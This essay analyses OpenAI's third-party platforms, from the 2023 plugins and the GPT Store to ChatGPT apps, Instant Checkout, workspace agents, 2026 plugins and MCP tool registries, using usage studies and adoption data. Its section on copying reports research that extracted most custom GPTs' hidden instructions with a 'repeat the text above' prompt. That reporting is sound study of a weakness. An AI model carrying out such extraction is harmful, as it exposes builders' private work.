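By June 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had reportedly conceded that plugins did not yet have product-market fit, meaning that not enough people wanted them as they were to sustain them. The programmer Simon Willison's *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF* cited a blog post, since withdrawn, that reported the remark. According to that post, Altman thought many companies had believed they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT when they really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps.

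Willison's own habits were consistent with the remark. He used ChatGPT's web browsing and code-running tools, both made by OpenAI, every day, but had not kept using any plugin from an outside developer. Echo owners had similarly kept the speaker and stopped using the skills. Willison also quoted the blogger Matt Rickard, who thought that people who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, while people who don't know find it hard to steer a chatbot towards it. Connie Chan had made the first point about Messenger bots in 2016, and it still applied despite better language technology.

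OpenAI then replaced plugins instead of improving them. In *Are plugins no longer available?*, a thread on its developer forum, a user quoted OpenAI's statement that a marketplace for custom GPTs would replace the plugin store. One developer in the thread was due to deliver a plugin to a client that day and did not know what to say. Gizmodo quoted another who thought plugins were better than custom GPTs. It also reported that an earlier update that let ChatGPT analyse PDF files had undercut many developers' products. OpenAI had therefore begun absorbing the functions of developers' products before the GPT Store existed. Plugins ended in April 2024, according to Coursera.

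### What a custom GPT consists of

A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, its builder can combine written instructions, example prompts, uploaded files and built-in tools such as web search or image generation. The builder can also connect it to outside services through either apps, which users link to their own accounts, or actions, which are requests that the builder defines, but not both.

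A teacher can make a revision tutor in ChatGPT without writing code. The teacher tells it to ask one question at a time and never to give away the answer, uploads the syllabus and shares a link. When a pupil opens the tutor, ChatGPT reads the instructions before the pupil's first message, and it can look things up in the syllabus. But if the tutor should also check the school's timetable, somebody has to build and run a service for the action to call, which is ordinary software development.

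OpenAI introduced custom GPTs at its developer conference on 6 November 2023. Altman promised a store and a share of OpenAI's revenue for the makers of the most useful and most popular ones. The store opened on 10 January 2024, at first only to paying subscribers. In *Introducing the GPT Store*, OpenAI promised to launch a revenue programme in the first quarter, beginning with payments to US builders based on how much people used their GPTs, but gave no rates. The first featured GPTs included ones from the hiking guide AllTrails, the design company Canva and the education charity Khan Academy, which already had their own users.

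### Three million GPTs, few conversations

OpenAI announced that users had created more than 3 million custom GPTs by the time the store opened. That is about 46,000 a day, and nearly 20 times the number of skills in Alexa's store after nine years. But the total includes private GPTs and abandoned experiments, and OpenAI did not say how many were public.

The store showed only the top 12 GPTs in each category and otherwise required a keyword search, so researchers could not get a full list from it. They used third-party catalogues, whose operators collect links from searches, social media and users' submissions.

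Zhao, Ikram and Kaafar (2024), in *GPTs Window Shopping*, analysed 334,348 GPTs that a community project had found by 20 January 2024. Only 28.5% had held more than ten conversations, but none was more than 11 weeks old and only paying subscribers could use them. They also found that 12 top GPTs accounted for about 33.7% of all conversations, and they describe those 12 as 0.36% of the sample. But 0.36% would be about 1,200 GPTs, so at least one of these numbers is wrong, though use was very concentrated either way.

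For *GPTZoo*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2024) collected a larger sample in May 2024 from GPTs App, then the biggest third-party catalogue. They removed faulty and duplicate entries, matched the rest to OpenAI's store by identification number and kept 730,420 GPTs. Of these, 414,720 (56.8%) had no conversations, 262,473 (35.9%) had 10, and the remaining 7.3% had more.

So many GPTs appear to have had exactly 10 conversations because OpenAI's store rounds its counts, showing 323,124 as "300K+". The "10" probably covers a range, and the "zero" may include GPTs with a few conversations. The figures for little-used GPTs still seem sound, but those for the most popular are more doubtful. The dataset has 5,026 GPTs with over a million conversations each but only 1,039 with between half a million and a million. Those totals would require more than 5 billion conversations in about six months, or 500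 for each of 10 million subscribers. The dataset is therefore not a reliable basis for working out the share of the most popular GPTs.

A third study, *A First Look at GPT Apps* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), monitored the market for longer. Early results appeared in February 2024, and a revised version covering ten months followed that November. In the revised version, over 80% of the GPTs in two third-party catalogues had fewer than 100 conversations. The top 1% received about 90% of daily use, compared with 74% for the top 1% of Facebook apps in 2007. Builders had never updated about three quarters of their GPTs.

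The three studies found the same overall pattern in the market, but they are not fully independent because they all relied on third-party lists and the same rounded counts from OpenAI.

The studies are less clear about when people stopped building. Zhao and colleagues' data show one peak in new GPTs after the November announcement and a rise before the store opened in January, but they end ten days after the opening, so they cannot show a lasting slowdown. In Zhang and colleagues' early results, one catalogue was still adding an average of 1,060 GPTs and 350 builders a day in the two months to 10 February. In the revised study, growth levelled off around May. A catalogue may add a GPT long after someone made it, so the real slowdown probably came somewhat earlier. OpenAI also began opening the store to people who didn't pay for ChatGPT in May. If the cross-side loop had been working, so many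 new potential users should have attracted more builders.

### What a conversation count leaves out

A conversation count does not show how many people used a GPT or whether they came back. A GPT with 1,000 conversations might have had 1,000 visitors who each tried it once, or 20 people who used it every week for a year. The second GPT is much more successful, but both would look the same in every dataset above. Nobody outside OpenAI has published retention figures for custom GPTs, so the evidence on repeat use is worse than it was for Alexa skills, where VoiceLabs measured a sample.

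The counts also give a one-line question the same weight as an afternoon's work. They are running totals, so a GPT that was popular for a week and then forgotten keeps its high number. They also leave out private GPTs, so one that a shop owner builds to answer suppliers' emails and uses every morning will never appear in a catalogue. Most of the 3 million GPTs were missing from the catalogues, and some of the most useful may have been among them.

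The 56.8% of GPTs with no conversations is not an ordinary failure rate, because many people probably made a GPT out of curiosity and never wanted an audience. Making one took minutes and cost nothing beyond a subscription. A low conversation count is much better evidence of failure when the builder hoped for a public audience.

### Payment and copying

OpenAI had promised to launch the programme in the first quarter of 2024. In late March it announced that it was testing payments with a small group of US builders, but it did not publish the amounts or a general formula. No wider scheme appears to have followed, whereas Amazon's rewards for skill makers lasted seven years.

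Some builders tried to make money elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues examined a smaller catalogue of GPTs submitted by their builders. Of its 1,863 builders, 439 identified themselves by a web domain, through which users could reach the builder's own site. New registrations of such domains jumped in November 2023, when OpenAI announced custom GPTs. The GPT then served as an advertisement for something sold on another site, much as a WeChat mini program does for a fruit seller.

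A builder who did find an audience could not easily protect it. Because a GPT's instructions sit in the same conversation as the user's messages, a user can ask for them. Zhang and colleagues asked 7,706 popular GPTs to repeat the text above, beginning with "You are a GPT", and 6,733 (87%) did. Asking again, and then asking in French and Dutch how to build an identical GPT, raised the total to 6,920, or nearly 90%. To check the results, the researchers rebuilt three GPTs from the extracted text, and their answers closely matched those of the originals.

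People did copy GPTs, and in one week of March 2024, the GPTs ranked third and eighth in the same category had identical instructions. But among the top 10,000 GPTs, only 91 had a counterpart with very similar instructions, and some of those came from the same builder. Users faced more confusion over names, since over 700 GPTs shared a name and a nearly identical description with at least one other GPT.

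Builders also had little information about how people used their GPTs. OpenAI does not let them view individual conversations, which protects users' privacy but hides where people give up. Administrators of business accounts can get usage reports, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*, but builders with ordinary paid subscriptions were still asking for analytics on OpenAI's community forum in January 2026. Publishers of Alexa news briefings had made the same complaint about missing usage data.

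### Use inside companies

Custom GPTs did much better inside organisations, where they didn't need to attract a public audience. OpenAI reported in late 2025 that about 20% of messages in ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large organisations, went through a custom GPT or a Project (a folder for a user's related chats, files and instructions).

This share is large, but OpenAI did not split it between GPTs and Projects, and a Project can be one person's filing system. Because it counts messages rather than users, a few heavy users could account for much of it. OpenAI also sells the product, so it has an interest in reporting high use. Even so, one message in five is far more use than one would expect from the public catalogues.

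Companies that used GPTs internally avoided most of the problems that builders had in the store. An employee who writes a GPT for checking expense claims can send the link to colleagues who need it every week, so they don't have to search for it. The GPT doesn't have to earn anything because the employer already pays the builder's salary, and copying it is harmless or even welcome. OpenAI also gave business customers a private section of the store from the start.

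Most of these GPTs are like the spreadsheet templates that circulate in an office, not products from outside developers. They are evidence that people will reuse saved instructions, but little evidence about whether strangers will go to a store to find them.

### OpenAI retires custom GPTs

OpenAI closed the product in stages, starting with individuals. By 18 August 2026, its help pages said that people with personal accounts, including paid ones, could no longer create or publish new GPTs, according to *Custom GPT does not reuse an Action response* (2026), a thread on its developer forum. On 11 September, it told business customers that it planned to retire custom GPTs. From 26 October, enterprise customers could no longer create new ones, except in workspaces for US government use.

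As of late November 2026, the standard retirement date was 11 December 2026. Government workspaces and customers with an approved extension had until 28 February 2027. OpenAI had originally set the extension deadline for 11 February, so the dates may still change.

The 2026 plugins replace custom GPTs and package instructions, reference files and connections to other software. According to França (2026), in *Por que a OpenAI desistiu dos GPTs personalizados* ("Why OpenAI gave up on custom GPTs"), a GPT's instructions become an agent skill, a folder of instructions that an AI agent reads. Its uploaded files become reference documents, and its connected apps carry over. Business customers get a migration tool, while OpenAI advises people with personal accounts to use Projects or plugins.

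A GPT can therefore keep its content but lose its audience. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* warns that access to a public GPT does not guarantee access to the plugin that replaces it. A public GPT made in an affected company's workspace will also disappear for outsiders who use it from personal accounts. By 18 November, a thread about lost access on OpenAI's community forum had 112 replies. Another builder on the forum asked how to turn a custom GPT into a small web app, much as some Alexa developers had turned their skills into phone apps.

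Developers who wrote ChatGPT plugins in 2023 had to rebuild them as GPTs with actions by April 2024, and then again as plugins in 2026. Between these rebuilds, they also had to keep up with model changes, because OpenAI automatically switches GPTs to a newer model when it retires an old one. A forum thread titled "GPT-5.1 broke my custom GPT actions" had 49 replies by January 2026.

### Why the public store failed

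Absorption seems the obvious cause in hindsight. The instructions in a custom GPT make up for something ChatGPT doesn't do by default. A builder in 2023 might have written a page on how to criticise an essay, covering structure first, then evidence, then style. A better model does most of this when asked for criticism, so the page adds little, even though OpenAI never copied it. Microsoft had to build a feature into Windows to displace an add-on, but one new model can displace thousands of GPTs at once, including many its makers have never heard of.

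Most GPTs were exposed to replacement by a better model. Fewer than 3% of those in Zhao and colleagues' sample used actions, and only about a third of the popular GPTs that Zhang and colleagues tested had uploaded files. The rest relied on instructions and ChatGPT's built-in tools. GPTs also cannot use ChatGPT's saved memories or a person's earlier conversations, so plain ChatGPT can use more information about a user than a specialised GPT can. Of the 12 most-used GPTs, 7 had actions, which fits this account because a connection to an outside service or database is harder for a better model to replace.

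However, the timing does not fit absorption as the main cause. Most public GPTs already had almost no users in January and May 2024, within seven months of the announcement, when the underlying models had changed little. If better models had destroyed a healthy market, use would have started high and fallen as each new model arrived. Companies were still sending many messages through GPTs and Projects in late 2025, when the models were much better. Saved instructions kept some value, and OpenAI is moving them into plugins rather than deleting them. A better explanation for the early failure is that many GPTs never added enough to ChatGPT.

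The early evidence for poor distribution is stronger. In *GPT Store Mining and Analysis*, Su, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that the store had only seven named categories in March 2024. One was called "DALL·E", after OpenAI's image generator, a name that newcomers might not recognize. There was no category for travel, health or finance. Descriptions were brief and vague, and users could not read other people's reviews. The most popular GPTs also changed slowly, with 196 appearing on Zhang and colleagues' weekly list of the 500 most-used GPTs every week for 21 weeks.

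A better directory might have helped people find good GPTs, but it would not have given them a reason to look. Builders could already share direct links, and third-party catalogues with far more categories (48 in one case) didn't produce much use for most of their listings. WeChat's mini programs succeeded without a store because people came across them where they were already paying for something. Companies provide a partial test of how much distribution mattered, since GPTs there had both good distribution and heavy use. But companies also had recurring tasks and paid builders, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered most.

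The lack of income explains less about the store's start than about what followed. Builders made 3 million GPTs before OpenAI had paid anyone, so they didn't need money to begin. But they needed a reason to maintain and improve their GPTs, and most never updated them. The levelling-off around May 2024, soon after the small pilot, could equally reflect disappointed builders giving up or the novelty wearing off. Payments alone would probably not have saved the store, as they had not saved Alexa skills.

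The most likely explanation is that these causes acted in sequence. Most GPTs gave people little reason to leave an ordinary chat, the store made the useful ones hard to find, and their builders had no income to fund their development. Better models then made it easier for OpenAI to drop the format. This ordering is a judgement, and figures on how many users returned to GPTs in 2024 and 2025 could show it to be wrong.

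The five claims come out differently for the public store and for companies:

| Claim | Public GPT Store | GPTs inside companies |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Right: ChatGPT was hugely popular, and the store opened to free users in 2024 | Right |
| Supply | Right about creation, wrong about upkeep | Right, though employees did the building |
| Repeat use | Probably wrong for most GPTs, but nobody has published retention | Probably right, from the share of messages |
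| Income | Wrong, apart from the small pilot | Does not apply, since employers pay the builders |
| Replacement | Wrong: no sign that GPTs displaced phone apps or websites | No evidence |

The 2023 plugins do worse than either. Only paying subscribers could use them, and within months OpenAI's chief executive doubted the demand for them.

A forecaster who predicted in January 2024 that companies would find custom GPTs useful was right. But people who compared the GPT Store to the App Store were claiming that outside developers would earn a living by building products for the public, and success inside companies should not count towards that claim.

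## Apps, checkout and plugins inside ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

In autumn 2025, while custom GPTs were still open to everyone, OpenAI made two more attempts to bring outside businesses into ChatGPT. Instant Checkout, which opened on 29 September, let people buy a product without leaving a chat. Apps followed a week later and let people use services such as Spotify inside a conversation. Both prompted predictions about AI agents that would shop and run errands for people, and these are the first agent forecasts old enough to check against outcomes.

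With OpenAI's Instant Checkout, the customer confirmed every step of a purchase. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* points out that agentic processes need more autonomy than this. Instant Checkout's results are therefore better evidence about selling things in a chat than about agents that buy on their own.

### How an app runs in a conversation

People have to find and open a custom GPT, but they can use an app within an ongoing conversation. They can call an app by name, as in "Spotify, make a playlist for my party this Friday", or ChatGPT can suggest one, according to OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025).

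When someone talks to ChatGPT about buying a home, it can offer the app of Zillow, a property site. The first time, ChatGPT asks the user to connect the app and explains what data Zillow may receive. It then sends the request to Zillow's server through MCP, the same open standard that Alexa+ uses. The app shows the results on a map in the chat, which the user can explore while continuing to type. VentureBeat described a demonstration in which a Coursera video stayed at the top of the screen while the user kept chatting below it.

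Developers write this interface themselves, and existing customers can log in to their usual accounts. Even a much better model would not have access to someone's Spotify account, so apps are less exposed to absorption than most custom GPTs were. Apps also take substantial software work to build, so they were never likely to number in the millions.

### Three hundred apps and little traffic

OpenAI told developers that apps would let them reach more than 800 million users "at just the right time". According to *OpenAI Debuts Features That Make ChatGPT More Like an OS* (Parisi, 2025), the company wanted ChatGPT to become more like an operating system, as Mark Zuckerberg had wanted for Facebook in 2007. Willison noted during the launch that OpenAI mentioned its custom GPTs but not the 2023 plugins.

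Seven companies had apps ready on 6 October, including Booking.com, Canva and Expedia. OpenAI promised to accept other developers' apps and open a directory by the end of the year, and it did both on 17 December. It did less well on its promise to explain how developers could make money. The Decoder reported in October that subscriptions and one-time payments were on the way. But when the directory opened, developers could only send users to their own websites or phone apps to buy physical goods. OpenAI wrote in *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025) that it was still "exploring" other options, including digital goods.

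By the end of March 2026, ChatGPT had about 300 integrations. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Improve Developer Experience Around Third-Party ChatGPT Apps* summarised a Bloomberg report that users had trouble finding these integrations, which had sent little traffic to partner companies. Some partners had received little data on how people used their apps, a problem Alexa developers and GPT builders had also complained about. Others found OpenAI's approval process slow. Some partners had deliberately limited what their apps could do, to keep payments and customer relationships to themselves. OpenAI conceded that the developer experience needed to improve.

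Small developers gave more exact numbers in a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *When Do Our Apps Surface To Users?*. One had about 50 users a day, 60% of whom used the app in earnest. The developer estimated that 5 million people a week asked ChatGPT questions the app could help with. If that estimate is right, the app reached about 7 in every 100,000 of them. The developer later reported that use had fallen to one or two people a day. Another developer saw no traffic at all. Disappointed developers are more likely to post, so these cases can't be used to estimate an average, but they match what larger companies told Bloomberg.

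The main cause seems to be that ChatGPT rarely suggested outside apps. The October announcement presented suggestions as a working feature, but in December OpenAI was still experimenting with them, and developers on the forum were asking whether they had started. An OpenAI employee replied that the directory's listings were "fairly manual". Сизов (2026), in *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків* ("OpenAI's latest features take aim at the app store model"), reports that OpenAI announced again at its developer conference on 29 September 2026 that ChatGPT would start suggesting apps during conversations.

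The claim about ChatGPT's reach was right, since its weekly users grew from 800 million to 1.2 billion in a year. Most developers gained little from this growth because those users had no way to come across their apps.

### Instant Checkout

OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025) describes how shoppers could buy products without leaving the chat. When a shopper asked for the best running shoes under $100, for example, ChatGPT showed products from across the web, some with a "Buy" button. The shopper tapped the button, confirmed the address and card, and paid. ChatGPT passed the order to the shop, which took the payment, handled delivery and returns, and paid OpenAI a small fee. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe also published the technical standard behind the feature, the Agentic Commerce Protocol, for other companies to use.

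The first sellers were American shops on Etsy. OpenAI said that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow "soon", along with multi-item carts and support for more countries. Walmart joined in November with about 200,000 products, according to *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026).

On the day of the launch, Fortune (2025) wrote that the feature could eventually take significant market share from Google's search advertising, and that chatbot shopping could upend e-commerce. Neither forecast had a date or a probability. According to Forrester, the hype in the following months implied that every consumer would buy in the chat and never visit a retailer's website again.

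OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, a little over five months after launch, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. Purchases would move to retailers' apps in ChatGPT or to their websites. On the same day, Daniel Danker, the Walmart executive in charge of the project, told investors that it had been "a very temporary moment in time", Retail Insight Network reported.

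Sources disagree about how many Shopify merchants took part. On 3 March Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, told an investor conference that about a dozen had. Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from 'Instant Checkout' ChatGPT feature months after launch* explains that Finkelstein was counting merchants selling through any AI tool, including Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, so the number for ChatGPT could have been lower. But Shopify had told Forrester about a month earlier that the number was closer to 30 and rising.

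Both figures may be correct if 30 merchants had set up the feature and a dozen of them were selling through it. Shopify did not publish a definition, so this is a guess, and some merchants may have dropped out instead. The difference hardly matters for scoring the forecast, because the promise of more than a million merchants was over 30,000 times the larger figure and over 80,000 times the smaller one.

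### Why people bought elsewhere

OpenAI's staff found that people used ChatGPT to research products but did not buy them there, according to a report by The Information summarised in Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026). The report relies on one unnamed person, but other evidence is consistent with it. Etsy told Modern Retail that ChatGPT was sending it useful traffic but that it had not seen a large volume of sales. In a March 2026 Forrester survey of regular users of AI search tools in the US, Britain and Canada, general questions and product research were the most common uses, and buying inside the tool was the least common.

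Product research in ChatGPT was already fairly common. In Forrester's December 2025 survey, 35% of Generation Z, 32% of Millennials and 23% of Generation X among American online adults had used it to look for products in the past month. A forecaster who multiplied the number of these users by an ordinary online purchase rate would have made much the same mistake as the analysts who forecast voice shopping from the number of Alexa devices.

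Walmart published the clearest comparison. Products sold inside the chat had about a third of the conversion rate of products that required a click through to its website. The two groups contained different products, so this was not a clean experiment. Danker thought customers disliked buying one item at a time because they expected five separate boxes, and many already had other items in their Walmart basket.

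Forrester also found that ChatGPT sometimes showed items that were out of stock. It got most of its product information from shops' websites or catalogue files. An executive at a large retailer told Modern Retail in October 2025 that the feature needed live stock data, coupons, loyalty schemes and in-store collection before it would be ready, but it never got them.

EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout* adds that OpenAI never built a system for collecting and paying state sales taxes. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a trade blog and because, under OpenAI's design, the shop was the legal seller and handled payment itself. The lack of a tax system could have discouraged merchants from joining, but nobody has shown how many it stopped.

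Merchants also wanted to keep their direct relationship with customers. With Instant Checkout, Etsy learned about shoppers mostly after they had bought something, and it told CNBC that its own app could supply data earlier. Marshal Cohen of the research firm Circana told Modern Retail that retailers want to show customers their other products, and that handing over the checkout would reduce them to commodity suppliers. OpenAI's explanation, on 24 March, was that the first version had not offered merchants enough flexibility.

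Missing stock data, tax and the wish to control customers help explain why so few Shopify merchants joined. They don't explain the weak sales at Etsy, which had millions of items available, or at Walmart, which had about 200,000. Those results suggest most shoppers had little reason to check out in the chat when the website was one click away and held their basket, saved address and loyalty account.

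### Too early, or a bad idea?

Payment analysts said the idea was sound but the timing was wrong. In American Banker's *Why OpenAI's checkout 'pivot' isn't a retreat from AI payments*, Chris Jones of PSE Consulting blamed the difficulty of connecting AI to the stock, tax, fraud and payment systems of thousands of merchants. Aaron McPherson of AFM Consulting predicted that agents would soon be able to use websites made for people, so AI companies would not need to connect to each shop. Stripe, which helped build Instant Checkout, admitted in February that agentic commerce had been "overhyped too early in some corners", but still thought it could be important for a generation.

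Walmart's experience is some evidence for this view. After leaving Instant Checkout, it put its own shopping assistant, Sparky, inside ChatGPT, where customers could log in and keep one basket. In a pilot, those users bought at about 70% of the rate of people who used Walmart's website, according to press reports that Forrester collected. If both of Walmart's comparisons had the same baseline, which isn't certain, Sparky users bought at about twice the rate of Instant Checkout users in the same chatbot. Instant Checkout's design therefore probably caused much of its failure, though the website still did better than Sparky.

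The largest figure comes from Alipay, the payment service linked to the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, which announced on 13 February 2026 that its AI payment system had handled 120 million transactions. Most came through Alibaba's chatbot, Qwen, where people mainly bought food and drinks from an Alibaba delivery service. This shows that people will buy through a chatbot in large numbers when they need something often and have already set up payment, two conditions that WeChat mini programs also met. But Alibaba and its affiliates run the chatbot, the shop and the payment service, so the case is poor evidence that independent merchants will join somebody else's chatbot. The total also equals only 0.4 purchases for each of Qwen's 300 million monthly users.

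OpenAI tried again on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which works much as McPherson had predicted. A dot, one of OpenAI's agents that run continuously in ChatGPT, fills a basket on a shop's website. The user checks the items and total, then approves the purchase with a fingerprint or face scan. Visa, Mastercard or American Express issues a substitute card number for that purchase, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. The shop still sets its prices and handles delivery and customer service, and it doesn't have to join a programme. CNBC reported that OpenAI takes no share of the sale for now.

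Some merchants, however, don't want AI agents as customers. *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that United Airlines had said two days earlier that it would block agents from booking tickets, and that Amazon already stops them from buying on its site. Other shops block agents by accident, or their fraud checks reject genuine purchases. In March, Forrester speculated that Instant Checkout might return as an Amazon "buy" button, since Amazon had just agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. By November that had not happened.

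Only American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, one of the paid plans, can use the Wallet, and OpenAI has published no sales figures. Chaya Nayak, OpenAI's product lead for payments, called the Wallet "the next step", according to Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026). OpenAI had used the same words about Instant Checkout in 2025. It is too early to say whether the idea is right this time, but a prediction that comes true late still loses points for missing its original date.

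### Workspace agents and the 2026 plugins

Custom GPTs had worked best inside companies, and OpenAI's next product was for companies only. On 22 April 2026 it introduced workspace agents, which a team builds and shares. An employee describes a recurring job, and ChatGPT helps turn it into steps, connect the right tools and test the result. The agent then runs on OpenAI's servers, on a schedule or when somebody asks for it in Slack. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the example of an agent that collects data every Friday, draws charts and sends the team a report.

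The makers of these agents can see how many times an agent has run and how many people use it, data that public developers lacked. The evidence that the agents are useful comes from OpenAI and its chosen customers. One customer, the software company Rippling, said that an agent now does sales research that used to take each salesperson five or six hours a week. After a free trial period, OpenAI began charging for use on 6 May.

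In April OpenAI also said it would soon help people convert their GPTs into workspace agents. By autumn its migration tool instead turned them into plugins, which OpenAI had first offered in March 2026 for Codex, its coding agent. In July it merged these plugins with the ChatGPT app directory, according to the software vendor Alpic. An app that had its own listing could now be part of a plugin. On 29 September OpenAI added extensions, which let a plugin open as a full-screen program within ChatGPT.

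| Product | What it is | Who can use it | How an outside developer can earn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| App, from October 2025 | A connection to an outside service, often with its own interface | People on most ChatGPT plans | By selling to users on the developer's own site |
| Workspace agent, from April 2026 | A shared agent for a team's recurring work | Members of one organisation | Not at all, since staff build it for colleagues |
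| 2026 plugin, in ChatGPT from July 2026 | A package of agent skills, apps or both | Anyone, through the public directory, or colleagues, through a private one | As for apps |

Outside developers can publish a plugin in the public directory once OpenAI has verified their identity. If a plugin connects to an outside service, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* asks for five test requests that the plugin should handle, three that it should turn down or question, and a video of it working. OpenAI reviews the submission, and the developer then decides when to publish.

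Earning money from a plugin is harder than publishing one. OpenAI doesn't appear to pay developers based on use, as it once promised to do for GPT builders, or to offer a general way to charge users inside ChatGPT. A plugin is therefore more useful to a company that already has paying customers than to a person with a clever agent skill and no other business. A stockbroker's plugin, for example, can let an American customer confirm a trade within ChatGPT, while the broker carries out the trade and earns its usual income.

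OpenAI announced two other sources of revenue for chosen partners in September. *Vibe Check* (Shipper, 2026) describes a Marketplace where large customers can buy approved partners' software with money they have already committed to spend with OpenAI. People can also use their ChatGPT subscription to pay for the AI in about 15 partners' own products, so those partners don't have to pay for it. This second arrangement fits Sam Altman's reported remark in 2023 that companies really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps.

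Shipper also tested dots for several days before their release. He found them too buggy to recommend, yet they became his main way of using ChatGPT. He is one enthusiastic reviewer, but if many users come to use ChatGPT mainly through dots, OpenAI's own agent will decide which outside plugins they come across. ChatGPT already uses installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant.

OpenAI is still adding plugins. On 18 November it launched a product for sales teams with more than 30 new or expanded partner plugins, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Links ChatGPT for Sales to More Than 20 Business Apps* (2026). OpenAI has not said how many people use a typical plugin or return to it in the second week, so outsiders can't measure repeat use. The supply of plugins is easier to check. Administrators of eligible business accounts can export the public catalogue with each plugin's developer,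 version and listing date, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*. An administrator could save a copy now and compare it with the catalogue in a year to see how many plugins remain and how many have a new version.

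## Agent tools, skills and enterprise marketplaces, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI's 2026 plugins combine agent skills with connections to outside services built with the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers also distribute both without OpenAI's help, and each has its own public directories. Cloud and business-software companies have opened stores where firms buy agents much as they buy other software. Vendors and journalists call all of these agent marketplaces, although much of what the public directories list is free code.

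### How an agent gets a tool from an MCP registry

An MCP server is a small program that offers an agent one or more tools, such as "search this database" or "send this email". *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent uses one. The application that runs the agent, such as a chatbot or a coding program, opens a separate connection to each server, retrieves the names and descriptions of its tools, and adds them to a single list that the language model can consult. If the user asks for a summary of the latest customer complaints, the model picks the complaints tool and sends a request. The server returns the records, and the model writes the summary.

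An MCP registry, such as Smithery, MCP.so or the official MCP Registry, is a directory of MCP servers. The user picks a server and either installs a copy on their own computer or gives the agent the web address of a copy that somebody else runs. From then on the model decides when to use the server's tools, so the user doesn't have to remember a tool's name, as Alexa users had to. But somebody still has to find the server and add it.

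### Counting servers

Guo and colleagues collected 17,630 server listings from six directories in the summer of 2025 and found that 8,656 (49.1%) were valid. Their filter removed empty placeholders, unchanged copies of other projects, templates and projects untouched for a year. On MCP.so, 43.4% of servers were valid, compared with 26.4% on MCP Market. The researchers checked 500 entries by hand and found that the filter was right about 93.5% of the time.

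The true share may be lower than 49.1%. Guo and colleagues also report that 21.9% of the valid servers had been inactive for more than a year, so the filter seems to have missed some projects it should have removed. Without them, about 37% of the listed servers would remain. Both figures measure upkeep, and a well-kept server may still have no users. A large share of dead listings is also not enough to predict failure, since WeChat's mini programs and phone apps also had many.

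*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, is the broadest study of use. Stein searched Smithery and GitHub for MCP servers created between November 2024 and February 2026, then used a language model to remove candidates that were not real MCP servers. This left 19,388 of the 73,338 candidates, which together offered 177,436 tools. The download data came from NPM and PyPI, two public software libraries.

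The number of public agent tools rose 36-fold, from about 4,900 in January 2025 to 177,000 in February 2026. Monthly downloads rose from 80,000 to 14 million, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?*, so downloads per tool grew roughly fivefold. This is the best sign so far that demand for agent tools is keeping up with supply. On Facebook in 2007, by contrast, the number of apps grew faster than the number of users.

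Demand is narrow, however. Software and IT work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Stein found that software's share was about 80% in Smithery's own usage counts, which include servers that people don't install. So far, MCP is mostly programmers building tools for other programmers. Forecasts that it will replace consumer apps depend on groups of users who have barely started using it.

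Big companies' servers also get much of the use. Stein identified official servers, which registered companies such as Stripe and GitHub publish for their own services. These servers accounted for about 5% of the tools but 58% of the 78 million downloads. The companies earn their money from the services these servers connect to.

Stein's data also suggest two ways outside developers could become unnecessary. First, general-purpose tools, which let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads over the 16 months. An agent that can use any website needs fewer specialized connections. Second, agents increasingly help write the tools. Among servers created in January 2025, 6% showed signs of AI help, compared with 62% in February 2026. Stein notes that agents may eventually make reliable tools for each task as needed. Users would then have little reason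 to search a registry.

### What downloads don't show

Download counts measure installations, not use. If a company's coding agent starts on a fresh virtual machine every working day and fetches the same server each time, that one customer could add 250 downloads a year and may never call the tool. Someone who uses a ready-made connector in a chatbot every day adds none. Stein warns that the figures may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, not what companies use routinely.

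The figures also cover only part of the market. Stein could match download data to 3,854 of the 19,388 servers, about a fifth. Servers that run remotely, on somebody else's computer, produce no downloads. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) compares two complete counts of the official registry, which had 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August, a gain of about 195 a day. Servers available only remotely rose from 42.6% to 49.7% of the total and overtook those available only for local installation. Two counts 39 days apart can't establish a trend, but by the second count downloads missed about half of the registry.

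Researchers can check directly whether a remote server is running, though this is hard too. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (2026) searched eleven sources for servers open to the internet and confirmed about 640. A commercial scan in May had estimated more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses, so 640 is a minimum. Its third search confirmed 464 servers, and its fourth, within 72 hours, confirmed only 296. Some of the missing servers may have been offline briefly, but a directory that lists them all as available overstates what an agent can reach at any moment.

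Settings files are another clue to usage because they record which servers a software project has told its agent to use. *MCP-Eco* (2026) uses these files to link servers to projects, but warns against treating a configured connection as actual use. None of these sources gives second-week retention, the measure that exposed the weakness of Alexa skills less than two years after their launch.

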